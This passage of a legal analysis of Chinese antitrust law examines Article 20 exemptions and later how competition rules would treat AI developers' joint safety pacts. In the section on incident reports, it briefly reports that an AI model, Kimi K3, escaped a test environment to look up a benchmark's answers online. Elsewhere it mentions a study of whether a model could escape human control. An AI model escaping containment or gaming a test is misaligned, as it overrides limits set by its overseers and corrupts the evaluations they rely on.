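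In its May 2016 draft guidelines on exemptions, the National Development and Reform Commission, then one of China's three antitrust agencies, proposed factors for judging whether an agreement severely restricts competition. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Competition law developments in East Asia* (2016) lists market shares, control over sales or purchasing, financial and technical strength, barriers to entry, and potential competitors. The article on Mondaq adds how much trading partners depend on the parties, and notes that these are essentially the factors for deciding whether a single company dominates a market.

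That similarity suggests using the AML's presumptions of dominance as a rough benchmark. The law presumes dominance when one firm has half of a market, two firms together have two-thirds, or three have three-quarters. Under the 2024 Judicial Interpretation, firms can rebut a presumption of joint dominance by proving that they still compete substantially with each other, or that other firms effectively constrain them as a group. Parties to an agreement could offer the same kinds of evidence. For example, three makers of bicycle locks that stop selling one weak model could show that they still undercut each other on every other lock, and that shops can easily buy from importers. But the benchmark is only an analogy, so a court could still find a severe restriction at much lower market shares.

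Competition from firms outside an agreement matters because customers can turn to them. Jiao explains that a group that tries to raise prices will fail, or succeed only briefly, if other firms supply most of the market. The Guangdong court may have had this in mind when it stressed the Shenzhen pest controllers' small market share.

The answer also depends on how the firms define the market. A court can, for example, imagine a single seller of the product and ask how customers would react if it raised the price. If firms compete mainly on quality, variety or innovation, the court can instead ask how customers would react if quality fell.

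Suppose some manufacturers agree to stop selling a cheap bicycle battery. If its buyers would switch to better batteries after a small price rise, both kinds belong to one market, and the agreement removes only some of the products in that market. If no other battery fits the buyers' bicycles, the cheap battery may be a market of its own, and the agreement would end sales in that market unless other manufacturers kept supplying it.

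Large benefits do not seem to excuse a severe restriction of competition. In a case about a vertical agreement, the court must find no anti-competitive effect if the proven benefits to competition clearly exceed the harm. For an exemption, however, the Interpretation requires the defendant to prove separately that the agreement does not severely restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits.

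### The European test

EU law exempts an agreement only if it does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which include a chapter on sustainability agreements, interpret this condition fairly generously. Some competition must remain, however large the benefits, but firms that all give up a polluting technology can meet the condition if they still compete on the price or quality of the final product. They can even eliminate competition for a limited time, provided that this does not affect competition afterwards.

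The Chinese condition looks harder to meet. Suppose the only two ferry companies on a strait agree that one will sail on the hour and the other on the half-hour, while each still sets its own fares. The agreement does not eliminate competition, because passengers who can wait thirty minutes can still choose between the companies. But a Chinese court could well find that it severely restricts competition, because passengers in a hurry may have no choice.

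The EU wording is stricter in other respects. An agreement fails if it creates even the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products, whereas Article 20 refers to competition in the relevant market.

Han and colleagues' proposal to exempt environmental agreements unless they eliminate competition entirely would bring Chinese law closer to EU law. Until the law changes, Chinese firms can use the European guidelines to identify which facts matter, such as how much competition remains and how long the restriction lasts, but they cannot rely on the European threshold. A Chinese court should be willing to consider duration, since it can already consider the scope, degree and duration of a restriction when a dominant firm forces its customers to deal only with it.

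### Can price fixing or an output limit ever pass?

The Mondaq article holds that, in practice, price fixing and other "hardcore" violations should never be exempted. Jiao gives two reasons for distrusting such agreements, though in a discussion of safe harbours. Price, quantity and territory are the most basic forms of competition, so restricting them nearly amounts to destroying the market mechanism, and enforcement experience suggests that these agreements rarely have clear benefits.

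But Article 20 can exempt any of the five named kinds of agreement, and some of its grounds describe agreements of those kinds. Firms that specialise under ground 2 may divide up the types of goods they sell, which SAMR's Provisions classify as market division. Firms that adopt a common standard may stop making particular models, which limits output. If all such agreements severely restricted competition by their nature, much of ground 2 would be useless.

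On the more convincing view, severity depends on the market and the agreement's terms, and the kind of agreement is only part of the evidence. Two tile makers that agree to stop selling a slippery tile can still undercut each other on the remaining tiles. If they also fix prices, customers have fewer tiles to choose from and lose the price competition that would have best protected them. An agreement to withdraw a dangerous product therefore has a realistic chance of meeting this condition, while a price agreement has very little chance.

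### Can a whole industry agree?

The European Commission's guidelines include an example in which every producer of washing machines agrees to phase out the least efficient models within two years. The agreement covers almost the whole market, and those models make up about 35% of sales. The Commission still thinks the agreement would probably qualify for exemption. Competition survives because the agreement affects only the range of models.

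Neither Article 20 nor SAMR's rules set a maximum market share for an exemption, so a Chinese industry could make the same argument. Its case would be weaker, because market share is one of the factors SAMR considers and the Chinese threshold is probably lower. The authorities also watch industry groups closely. Huanqiu reported in February 2026 that they had already taken antitrust action that year over an alliance in the polysilicon industry, which supplies the raw material for most solar panels. The government wants to curb ruinous price wars, but the authorities acted anyway, so an industry cannot assume that an officially approved goal will protect it.

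An agreement may need to cover most of an industry to work, but the more firms it covers, the harder it is to prove that the restriction is not severe. The Commission notes that if only two of ten washing-machine makers dropped their polluting models, customers could buy the same kind of machine from the other eight. The agreement would therefore hardly reduce pollution and would do little harm to competition.

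The battery makers introduced earlier can reduce this problem through the terms they choose. If they agree to withdraw a fire-prone battery, these facts would probably matter most:

| | Suggests a severe restriction | Suggests a milder one |
|---|---|---|
| The old battery | Most of the market's sales | A small part of the range |
| Price | The makers agree on it or discuss it | Each maker sets its own |
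| Design | One approved design | Any design that passes the fire test |
| Entry | Newcomers need a member's patent | Newcomers can use the test and the technology on fair terms |
| Duration | No end date or review | The makers review the ban as batteries improve |

None of these facts is decisive, but an exemption would be very unlikely if every maker took part and most of the facts in the middle column were also present.

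### What counts as a benefit to consumers

In assessing the consumers' share, SAMR must consider whether consumers gain from the agreement in price, quality, variety and similar respects. The 2016 draft also mentioned innovation, higher output and greater convenience.

Avoided harm should count as a gain in quality, even if buyers do not notice it in daily use. The proper comparison is with what would have happened without the agreement. If batteries made without the agreement would have burned down ten flats in every 100,000, and those made under it burn down three, buyers gain from the difference.

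It is hard to prove that an agreement prevented a fire. The European Commission expects benefits to be objective, concrete and verifiable, with an estimate of their size. The Chinese courts set a similar standard in the driving-school case, where they required "concrete and real" effects. For batteries, fire records and laboratory tests could support such an estimate. For a danger that has never caused an accident, the firms would have to rely on tests and expert forecasts, which an opponent can dispute more easily.

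Future gains should count too, because the test under both Article 20 and the Interpretation is whether consumers *can* share the benefits. The European guidelines allow a delay but require larger benefits to make up for it, and they discount future gains to present value. Suppose safer house wiring costs 4 more and avoids a loss of 7. If the loss would have occurred in five years, avoiding it is worth about 5.5 today at a discount rate of 5% a year, so the buyer gains. If it would have occurred in fifteen years, avoiding it is worth about 3.4, less than the extra cost.

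Chinese law does not prescribe a discount rate or require discounting. But *Sustainability Deficit in China's Competition Law* found that judges give less weight to uncertain or long-term benefits, so it would help firms to show that the gains are large enough even on a cautious estimate.

### The withdrawn battery in figures

Suppose the makers' agreement raises the price of a battery from 100 to 104. The new battery is safer, so the expected fire loss for each battery sold falls from 10 to 3. "Expected" means the average over all batteries, most of which never burn. Whether consumers benefit depends on who bears that loss:

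| | Old battery | New battery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Expected fire loss | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| **Total cost to society** | **110** | **107** | **−3** |
| Buyers' cost if they bear all the loss | 110 | 107 | −3 |
| Buyers' cost if neighbours bear half the loss | 105 | 105.5 | +0.5 |
| Neighbours' loss in that case | 5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

If buyers bear the whole loss, they pay 4 more for the battery but save 7 in fire damage, so they clearly share the benefits. They would be worse off only if the price rose above 107.

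If neighbours bear half the loss, battery buyers still pay 4 more but save only 3.5, so they are slightly worse off even though society gains as much as before. With these figures, buyers gain only if they bear more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the loss.

Liability rules can change this result. If owners had to compensate their neighbours fully for fire damage, buyers would again bear the whole loss, and their cost would drop from 110 to 107.

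In these figures, the entire price rise is a real cost of making safer batteries. If part of it were extra profit, society would gain more than 3, but buyers would be no better off. The figures also cover only people who still buy a battery at 104. A full analysis would have to include the loss to people who could afford no more than 100 and can no longer buy one.

The averages also hide differences between buyers. Someone who charges the battery in an empty yard pays 4 more for very little extra safety. The test in the European guidelines is the overall effect on consumers in the market, so an agreement can still be exempt if a few buyers lose out. In the washing-machine example, the average buyer recovers the higher price through lower bills within one to two years, and the overwhelming majority do so within four. Article 20 refers to "consumers", which also seems to mean consumers as a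 group.

### Gains to people outside the market

The neighbours' gain of 3.5 is difficult to count because, under the European Commission's guidelines, the benefits must go to consumers of the products that the agreement covers. A gain to other people can still count in two ways.

One way is through what buyers are willing to pay to benefit others. Some people choose a cleaner washing liquid because it pollutes rivers less, even if it washes no better. If battery buyers would on average pay at least 0.5 more to protect their neighbours, that would cover their loss. The makers could survey buyers to show this, but people often say they would pay more than they actually do.

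This creates a problem for the battery makers. To prove necessity, they might show that most buyers still chose the cheaper battery despite a safety label. But those sales figures are also evidence that buyers do not value their neighbours' safety enough to pay for it. The washing-machine makers avoid this problem because their customers save money themselves. Studies in that example show that buyers ignored the savings because they found it hard to weigh lower future bills against a higher price today.

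The other way is through what the guidelines call collective benefits, which reach a wider part of society whether or not individual buyers care about them. The firms can count the share that goes to their own customers. They must provide evidence of the benefits, identify who receives them, and show that their customers belong to that group or substantially overlap with it. The customers' share, together with any other benefits to them, must also outweigh the harm they suffer.

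Many battery buyers also live near other buyers, so they share in the neighbours' gain of 3.5. As a group, buyers are 0.5 short, so they break even if they receive one-seventh of that gain. In a district where they receive half of it, perhaps because many delivery riders live there, they recover 1.75 and end up 1.25 better off.

The overlap does not always exist. In the Commission's example, clothing is made from cotton that needs less water and fertiliser. The environmental benefits arise where the cotton grows, and most of the people who wear the clothes live elsewhere.

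Europe has debated whether this approach is too strict. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* notes that the Commission still requires full compensation for consumers in the relevant market, whereas the Dutch competition authority's draft guidelines do not. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is more permissive than the Commission on climate agreements, according to JD Supra's *Environmental sustainability agreements*. The CMA's *Draft Sustainability Guidance document* says industry cooperation will probably be necessary to meet Britain's climate commitments. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb urged the CMA to extend its climate approach to pollution and biodiversity threats with worldwide impact, though this would still not cover safety hazards such as a fire in a stairwell.

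### Must Chinese consumers end up better off?

Article 20 does not settle whether consumers must be compensated in full. On a strict reading, they share the benefits only if they are no worse off overall, as in the EU. The battery makers would then fail by 0.5 if neighbours bear half the fire losses and the court ignores any overlap between buyers and neighbours. On a looser reading, consumers need only receive a real part of the benefits. The makers would then pass, because buyers avoid 3.5 of the 7 in fire losses.

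The looser reading is closer to the statute, which does not require the benefits to outweigh the costs. Unlike the EU treaty, the statute also does not require consumers' share to be "fair". The looser reading fits ground 4 better too, because few agreements that mainly benefit the public could qualify if buyers always needed full compensation. The neighbours' safety would establish the public interest, and the buyers would only need to share in that benefit.

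The obvious objection to the looser reading is that firms could charge a great deal for a small benefit. If the new battery cost 130, buyers would still have fewer fires, but it would be odd to call them beneficiaries. The one sentence on this point in SAMR's Provisions also fits the strict reading fairly well, because its test is whether consumers gain in price as well as quality. Supporters of the looser reading could reply that the other conditions already guard against such a price. A price of 130 would suggest that the agreement had severely restricted competition, or that the makers had added unnecessary restrictions.

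The looser reading seems slightly better for agreements under ground 4, but the makers cannot count on a court to adopt it. They would be safer if buyers also gained on the strict reading. If neighbours bear half the loss, buyers break even at a price of 103.5. Agreeing to charge that would be price fixing, so the makers have to leave each other free to compete and hope that competition brings the price down.

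## The lack of a safe harbour or advance approval for agreements between competitors

The battery makers would like to know before July whether their agreement is lawful, but Chinese law gives them no formal way to find out. Since 2022 the AML has had a safe harbour, which allows agreements when the parties' market shares are below a set threshold, but it covers only vertical agreements. SAMR also has no procedure for approving an agreement between competitors in advance.

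### The safe harbour for vertical agreements

The legislature added the safe harbour to Article 18 and left the thresholds to SAMR, which set them in December 2025. They took effect on 1 February 2026 and depend on the type of restriction. If a supplier fixes its dealers' resale prices or sets a minimum, each side must have less than 5% of its relevant market, and annual turnover in the goods covered must be below RMB 100 million (about USD 14 million). For other vertical terms, such as exclusive sales territories, each side needs a share below 15%. SAMR had proposed a turnover limit of RMB 300 million for these terms but dropped it. Greenberg Traurig's *China Introduces the Block Exemption for Vertical Constraints* (2025) suggests that SAMR may have done so because it wants to relax its control of vertical agreements.

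The firms must meet the thresholds in every year of the agreement, and a supplier must add up the shares of dealers in the same market. Suppose a tool maker sets minimum prices for twelve shops, each with 0.5% of the retail market. Their combined share is 6%, so the agreement falls outside the safe harbour.

Even inside the safe harbour, firms have only a presumption of legality, which evidence of harm can defeat, according to SAMR's drafting notes. Once a firm proves that it meets the thresholds, the authority or the claimant must prove that the agreement harms competition, according to Jones Day's *China's Safe Harbor for Vertical Monopoly Agreements Finally Lands* (2026). A firm can claim the safe harbour only after an investigation has begun. Goldstein explains that it must then apply with evidence of its ownership, market shares and turnover. After accepting the claim, the authority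 can still investigate again if the information was untrue or incomplete, or if circumstances change materially.

Competitors do not have even this limited protection. If two tool makers with 1% of the market each agreed on a minimum price, they would break the law unless they qualified for an exemption. Yet either could probably lawfully impose the same minimum price on a small shop.

An October 2021 draft of the amendment put the safe harbour in a separate article that covered every kind of monopoly agreement, unless evidence showed that the agreement restricted competition. The final text moved it into the article on vertical agreements, and Jiao infers from this that the AML has no safe harbour for agreements between competitors.

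### The 20% threshold for intellectual property

Article 13 of the 2019 guidelines on intellectual property provides a partial exception outside the AML. The authorities do not normally treat an agreement involving intellectual property as a monopoly agreement if the competitors who made it have a combined market share of no more than 20%. If market shares are unavailable or misleading, the firms can instead show that at least four substitute technologies are available at reasonable cost from independent owners. Neither option applies if there is evidence that the agreement restricts competition.

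Jiao points out that this exception applies only to the catch-all category, so it does not protect any of the five named kinds of agreement.

Suppose the gas-boiler makers together have 18% of the market and license their burner patents to each other through a joint laboratory. If each remains free to do other research, SAMR would normally leave them alone. If they also agree to close their own burner projects, they restrict new technology and lose the benefit of the threshold. The threshold therefore helps mainly with agreements that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, since SAMR must have evidence of harm before it can ban an agreement under the catch-all.

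The threshold's legal force is also uncertain, because the guidelines are not a statute and SAMR's binding 2023 rules on intellectual property provide only that the specific thresholds "may" follow them. The revised Provisions give priority to special safe-harbour rules for particular industries or agreements, but CMS notes that it is unclear whether the guidelines count as such rules. Goldstein reports that SAMR's explanation of the revision names only the 2023 intellectual property rules as such a rule.

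Settling that question might not help competitors, because the clause on special rules in SAMR's June 2025 draft concerned only the safe harbour in Article 18, which is for vertical agreements. Competitors with a combined market share below 20% can therefore cite the guidelines as a reason for SAMR not to act against them, but they probably have no right to that treatment.

### How China mixed two European models

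Jiao argues that these rules conflict because China borrowed from two different EU safe harbours without keeping them apart.

The European Commission's notice on agreements of minor importance, often called the *de minimis* notice, treats agreements between firms with small market shares as too harmless for the EU ban to apply. The EU's block exemptions cover agreements that restrict competition but whose benefits are presumed to outweigh the harm. Their market-share thresholds can be higher because they cover only types of agreement that usually have large benefits. Neither the notice nor the block exemptions normally protect price fixing, output limits or market division.

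The table uses the EU figures that Jiao gave in 2023:

| Rule | Competitors' combined share | Each party's share in a vertical agreement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU *de minimis* notice | 10% | 15% | The ban does not apply |
| EU block exemptions | 25% for research, 20% for specialisation or technology licensing | 30% | The agreement is presumed exempt |
| AML Article 18 | No safe harbour | Below 5% for resale prices, with a turnover limit; below 15% for other terms | The agreement is presumed harmless |
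| China's intellectual property guidelines | 20%, for the catch-all only | 30%, for the catch-all only | Normally not a monopoly agreement |
| China's car industry guidelines | No safe harbour | Below 30%, for some limits on territories and customers | The agreement is presumed exempt |

In Jiao's view, the intellectual property guidelines combine the legal effect of the EU's *de minimis* notice with the market share thresholds of its block exemption for technology licensing. They treat competitors with 20% of a market as harmless, although the EU notice sets the limit at 10%, so harmful agreements could escape the law altogether. An earlier draft of the guidelines, which Mondaq describes, is consistent with this view. Like a block exemption, it presumed that competitors with a combined share below 15% met the conditions for exemption. The final text raised the threshold to 20% and changed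 the legal effect.

The car guidelines work like a block exemption, but Jiao reads Article 18 as authorising only a *de minimis* rule, which leaves the guidelines without a clear basis in the AML.

Jiao would put both models into the statute. A *de minimis* rule would set different thresholds for vertical agreements and agreements between competitors, and SAMR could write block exemptions for particular types of cooperation between competitors. Both would exclude price fixing and similar restrictions. Jiao also suggested a lower threshold for resale prices than for other vertical terms, which SAMR adopted in its 2025 revision.

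This reform would help small research groups more than firms that want to withdraw a dangerous product. An agreement that works only if most of an industry joins would exceed every threshold in the table, and an agreement to stop selling a product limits output.

A European exception is more relevant to safety. According to Jiao, Commission guidance from 2014 lets firms use the *de minimis* notice even for a normally excluded restriction if it is objectively necessary for a legitimate aim, such as health or safety. Jiao's example is a group of firms that must close production lines for energy-hungry products to meet their environmental duties. Chinese competitors have no equivalent rule, so they would have to make the same argument under Article 20.

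### Why firms cannot get an answer in advance

Article 20 works as a defence. The Provisions set out how an authority decides on an exemption during an investigation, but they do not let firms apply for one before they act.

Firms planning a merger are in a better position, because above certain thresholds they must notify SAMR and wait for its decision. SAMR reviewed 706 mergers in 2025 and finished nearly 86% of them within 30 days under a simplified procedure, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026).

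Competitors can sometimes use this procedure by forming a joint venture, but SAMR may refuse permission. In January 2026 it prohibited a joint venture among gas suppliers in Foshan to build and run storage and distribution stations for bottled gas. SAMR found that the local market was highly prone to coordination and that the venture would greatly increase its owners' control. It told the suppliers of these concerns, but they did not offer commitments in time. Even if SAMR had approved the stations, that approval would probably not have covered a separate promise between the owners about gas prices.

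Firms can informally ask officials for their view of an agreement, but the Provisions do not make the reply binding. Asking is also risky once the firms have signed, because voluntary reports by firms are one of the listed ways an authority can discover a suspected monopoly agreement. The authority must then open a case if it has preliminary evidence that the firms made such an agreement, the matter is within its remit and the time limit for penalties has not passed. The battery makers would therefore be safer showing officials a draft before signing.

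SAMR's plans for 2026 to 2030, which an official described on 2 December 2026, include better guidance for merging firms before they file and faster reviews of deals in fields such as computer chips, new batteries and AI for robots. For restrictive agreements, SAMR plans general compliance guidance and uniform standards for setting fines. Those standards would help competitors estimate a fine, but not determine whether their agreement is lawful.

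### The 2016 draft and the Shanghai opinions

China came closer to offering advance advice in May 2016, when the National Development and Reform Commission published its draft guidelines on exemptions. Firms would still have assessed their own agreements and claimed an exemption only during an investigation. But according to Mondaq, the draft allowed consultation in two situations. Firms could consult the authority if their agreement might affect competition in several jurisdictions and they also planned to seek an exemption elsewhere. A national trade association could consult it about an agreement that mattered to its whole industry.

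The six battery makers might have used the second option if their association was national. A local association, or a few firms acting without an association, would have had to wait for an investigation.

Under the draft, the authority could also have collected opinions and data from other government agencies and third parties during its investigation, and it would have published its exemption decisions. Mondaq criticised the draft for offering only two outcomes, an exemption or a penalty. The draft did not clearly allow the authority to approve an otherwise acceptable agreement on condition that the firms removed one harmful term.

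The draft was one of six that the Commission prepared for the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission. Those on intellectual property and the car industry became final guidelines in January 2019, but the one on exemptions apparently never did. SAMR's Provisions keep almost the same factors for deciding whether an agreement falls under an exemption ground, but they don't include the draft's consultation procedure.

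The Shanghai pricing bureau's trial opinions of September 2015 were even narrower in scope. They applied only if at least one of the firms was registered in the city's free trade zone and the affected market was Shanghai. The opinions presumably lapsed in 2017, when their two-year term ended.

They are still of interest because they explained what "no severe restriction" meant. According to CMS, firms could rely on any of the following:

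- the restrictions went no further than was imperative for the agreement's purpose;
- the firms could still compete for a substantial part of the products concerned;
- the firms' market shares were relatively low; or
- other relevant circumstances.

The first two resemble the EU conditions on indispensability and remaining competition. Under this reading, firms with high market shares could still show that their restriction was not severe. CMS expected pricing bureaus elsewhere to refer to the opinions, but the opinions do not bind SAMR. A court would now require separate proof of necessity.

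### When SAMR closes a case

Without advance approval, the most a firm can get from SAMR is a decision to end an investigation because Article 20 applies. To help keep decisions consistent, the Provisions require a provincial authority to report to SAMR before it closes a case and to file the decision with SAMR afterwards. Authorities must also publish their decisions, so a single well-reasoned exemption could guide many other firms.

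A closing decision has no fixed term, and the Provisions do not define the major change in circumstances that requires the authority to investigate again. Suppose SAMR exempts the battery makers' agreement, and two years later most of their rivals leave the market. The restriction on competition may now be severe, even though the six makers have not changed their agreement. A cheap additive that makes every battery safe could also end the exemption, because the ban on the old models would no longer be necessary.

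It is also unclear whether firms could be fined for the time before the change. The Provisions do not rule this out, although it would be unfair to punish firms for conduct that the authority had exempted on correct information. The makers can reduce the risk by reviewing the agreement regularly and ending any restriction that is no longer justified. They would still have to defend the agreement under Article 20 if a customer sued, because a closing decision does not bind the courts.

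### Commitments

Firms under investigation can instead offer to remove the effects of their conduct. Their written application must describe the suspected agreement, what measures they will take and by when. The authority considers the seriousness, duration and effects of the conduct, and whether the measures are likely to work. If it accepts, it suspends the investigation and monitors the firms, and it can close the case once they have done what they promised. It must resume the investigation if they break their promises, if the relevant facts change substantially, or if they gave it incomplete or untrue information.

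Commitments would suit the boiler makers whose joint laboratory came with a ban on rival burner research. They could offer to lift the ban within a month and keep the laboratory. Commitments thus allow some of the flexibility that, according to Mondaq, the 2016 draft lacked, but the firms have to give up the restriction, which an exemption would let them keep.

The battery makers cannot use commitments because their agreement limits output. Commitments are possible for boycotts, restrictions on new technology, and agreements in the catch-all category.

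The firms' options can therefore depend on how the authority classifies their agreement. Commitments are possible for a promise not to develop a more powerful burner, because it restricts new technology, but not for a promise to stop making an existing burner, because that limits output. If one agreement contains both promises, the authority would probably have to refuse commitments, at least for the promise on output.

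### Exemptions created by law or the State Council

Ground 7, which covers other cases that a law or the State Council provides for, could give firms certainty before they act. For example, the State Council could adopt a rule allowing makers of electric-bicycle batteries to agree on a date for withdrawing models that fail a fire test.

Under Article 20, only the legislature and the State Council can create exemptions under ground 7, so a ministry, a city government or SAMR could not do so on its own authority. Any exemption they create would also have to cover the agreement in question. For example, a State Council plan that calls for safer batteries makes it easier to argue that safety is a public interest under ground 4, but it does not authorise six manufacturers to stop selling a cheaper product.

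Ground 7 is harder to apply to guidelines from the State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission. It might supply the legal basis that Jiao finds missing for the presumed exemptions in the car guidelines. But the commission is only a body under the State Council, and a court might require a rule from the State Council itself.

The government may often find it simpler to issue a mandatory standard. Ground 7 is more useful when officials want the firms to settle the details among themselves, such as which firm uses a scarce testing laboratory first.

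### Pressure from officials

When officials abuse their powers to bring about an agreement, the firms still face the usual penalties under the Provisions. A firm that proves the officials forced it to agree, directly or in a disguised way, *may* receive a lighter or reduced penalty.

The firm therefore needs evidence that it was compelled, and evidence of encouragement is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a city agency sends the battery makers a letter threatening to withdraw their licences unless they all stop selling a certain model. That letter could reduce their fines. If the agency had only praised the industry for its self-discipline, the makers would have little evidence to give SAMR.

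The battery makers would do better to ask the agency for the legal basis of its demand before agreeing to anything. If the agency can point to a mandatory standard, each maker can comply alone. If it can point to a law or a State Council rule that permits the agreement, they can rely on ground 7. If it can point to neither, they would have to justify the agreement under another exemption ground, just as if the agency had never contacted them.

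## Which terms of an AI safety pact the prohibition would catch

Chinese AI developers have signed several joint safety pledges since 2024. All are voluntary, and in most of them each company promises to manage its own risks but accepts no limits on what it sells, so they probably fall outside Article 17. The article would probably prohibit a stricter pact under which developers held back products or stopped research.

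### What Chinese developers have already promised

Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, were the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in December 2024. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was not among them. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

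The signatories promised to appoint safety teams, test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose their models' limitations, and research new risks. But each company sets its own "safety risk baselines". The text contains no common pass mark and no promise to withhold a model that does badly.

In July 2025 CAICT and other institutions released a successor, the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework; full text in 中国信通院 [CAICT], 2025). It adds pledges to guard against misuse in high-risk settings and to share experience of managing risks internationally. CAICT plans to follow up with disclosure and testing.

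Some Chinese developers have made a stricter promise abroad. Zhipu's chief executive welcomed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments when the UK government announced them at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies had since joined. Signatories must define which severe risks they consider intolerable. They promise that in extreme cases they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the alliance's 2024 commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones, but they leave out this promise.

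Two more pacts on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, followed in 2026. In July, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 other companies signed one on personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, issued a self-discipline convention with eight measures. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) describes the convention as carrying out a government policy of stronger industry self-discipline.

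The safety measure in the November convention comes closest to real coordination. Cui (2026) reports in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* that the signatories want to assess risks in advance, build circuit breakers that stop an agent that behaves abnormally, and set up a joint mechanism for sharing risk information and handling incidents. The convention has no compulsory force, according to DoNews (2026), though the founders accepted oversight by industry associations and the public.

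### Why a voluntary pledge can still be an agreement

None of this wording keeps a pledge outside the AML, because the ban applies whether or not an agreement is enforceable. Prohibited contracts are generally void, so a ban limited to enforceable agreements would cover almost nothing.

A pledge restricts competition when each firm can rely on its rivals to keep it. If four ski schools sign a "non-binding statement of intent" not to teach on Sundays, and all four close every Sunday that winter, the statement has had the same effect as a contract. Monitoring would make a restrictive pledge more credible, so CAICT's planned disclosure and testing would strengthen its effect, but they do no harm when the pledge is only to have a safety team.

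The 2024 commitments are therefore probably an agreement under the AML, but not a *monopoly* agreement, because they leave each signatory free to decide what to build, when to release it and what to charge.

The host of a pact may also be liable. The State Administration for Market Regulation's Provisions bar trade associations from organising restrictive agreements, including those in the form of minutes or memoranda. This ban covers only associations with legal personality, so it may not apply to a looser alliance. A firm outside the pact can still be liable as an organiser if it plays a decisive or leading role in choosing the members or the main terms.

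Developers can also take similar steps without an agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes several from the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, and DeepSeek commissioned a study of whether its model could escape human control. Zhipu reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it in stages, while Alibaba kept its more powerful model closed.

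These steps do not look like a concerted practice. They differ from one another, and each company had an obvious independent reason to act because officials had announced plans for AI legislation. If all four had instead removed the same feature in the same week after meeting at the alliance's office, SAMR would have similar conduct and evidence of contact, and the companies would need a good explanation.

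### A model pact with six terms

Suppose five competing Chinese developers sign a pact with the following terms. The last column gives each term's most likely classification under Article 17.

| Term | What each member promises | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Incident reports | To tell the other members about serious safety incidents within a week | Outside the ban, unless the reports reveal commercial plans |
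| (b) Safety tests | To run the same tests before each release, and release only models that pass | Testing alone is outside the ban; the pass mark limits output |
| (c) Training data | To remove an agreed list of dangerous material | Catch-all, or a restriction on new products if the list is broad |
| (d) Capability threshold | To hold back models above an agreed level until agreed safeguards exist | Limits output, or restricts new products if it also stops development |
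| (e) Training pause | To stop all training runs above a set amount of computing | Restricts new technology |
| (f) Refusal to deal | Not to trade with developers that have not signed | Joint boycott |

The catch-all requires evidence of harm, unlike the named kinds, and this difference matters most for term (c). No Chinese decision on an AI safety pact is known, so these classifications rest on the wording of the rules.

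### Incident reports and safety tests

An incident report is useful because it describes a technical failure that other developers may be able to prevent. In August 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A report on how it got out and how to fix the vulnerability would not limit any recipient's freedom to compete.

The same report becomes risky if it adds that Moonshot will delay its next model until March and keep its current prices. The Provisions forbid competitors from using data, algorithms or technology to exchange sensitive information and thereby reach any of the five named kinds of agreement. Even without an express promise, the exchange could help prove a concerted practice. Members could avoid most of this risk by sending reports to an independent engineer, who would remove launch dates, prices and customers' names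 before passing the reports on.

"Joint handling" of incidents, as in the November convention, needs a clearer definition. If it means that each company repairs its own agent after a shared warning, it falls safely under term (a). If the members decide together to suspend a type of agent, they are limiting output. If they jointly cut off one rival's agent, they may be organising a boycott.

In term (b), the promise to run common tests and publish the results restricts very little, because a developer whose model scores badly can still release it and let customers judge. But the pass mark limits output, because a model that fails could not be sold. Developers could still sell as many copies of a passing model as they like, and could argue that they have therefore agreed on quality, not output. But the battery makers could make the same argument, and they too have agreed to keep certain products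 off the market.

The developers might not need their own pass mark. By July 2026, Chinese authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Each developer could follow the official benchmark independently, just as it could follow a recommended national standard.

### Dangerous training data

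Moonshot, acting alone, has already tried the idea behind term (c). Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, so Moonshot could not recall it if criminals misused it.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

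| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Article 17 does not apply to this decision because Moonshot made it alone, but a joint decision would affect competition. The cuts left Moonshot's model 4.7 percentage points behind DeepSeek's, when it would otherwise have been 4.8 points ahead. Some customers want this ability for good reasons, such as finding flaws in their own software before an attacker does. If Moonshot and DeepSeek agreed to make the same cuts, neither could win those customers from the other by offering a more capable model.

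The figures also show why a developer might want such an agreement, because Moonshot accepted a lower score while its rival did not have to. The cuts may have improved safety only a little, since they reduced the score modestly and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

The classification of a joint version depends on what is on the list. If the five developers agree to remove only recipes for nerve agents, no named kind of agreement clearly fits. Hardly any lawful customer will notice the removal, so SAMR would struggle to show the harm that the catch-all requires. If they agree to remove everything about software flaws, they may be unable to develop models for security testing, and the agreement would then be a restriction on new products, the fourth named kind.

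An open-ended list is risky for the same reason. If members can add topics by majority vote, three of them could vote to remove the material that a fourth built its best product on.

### Capability thresholds and training pauses

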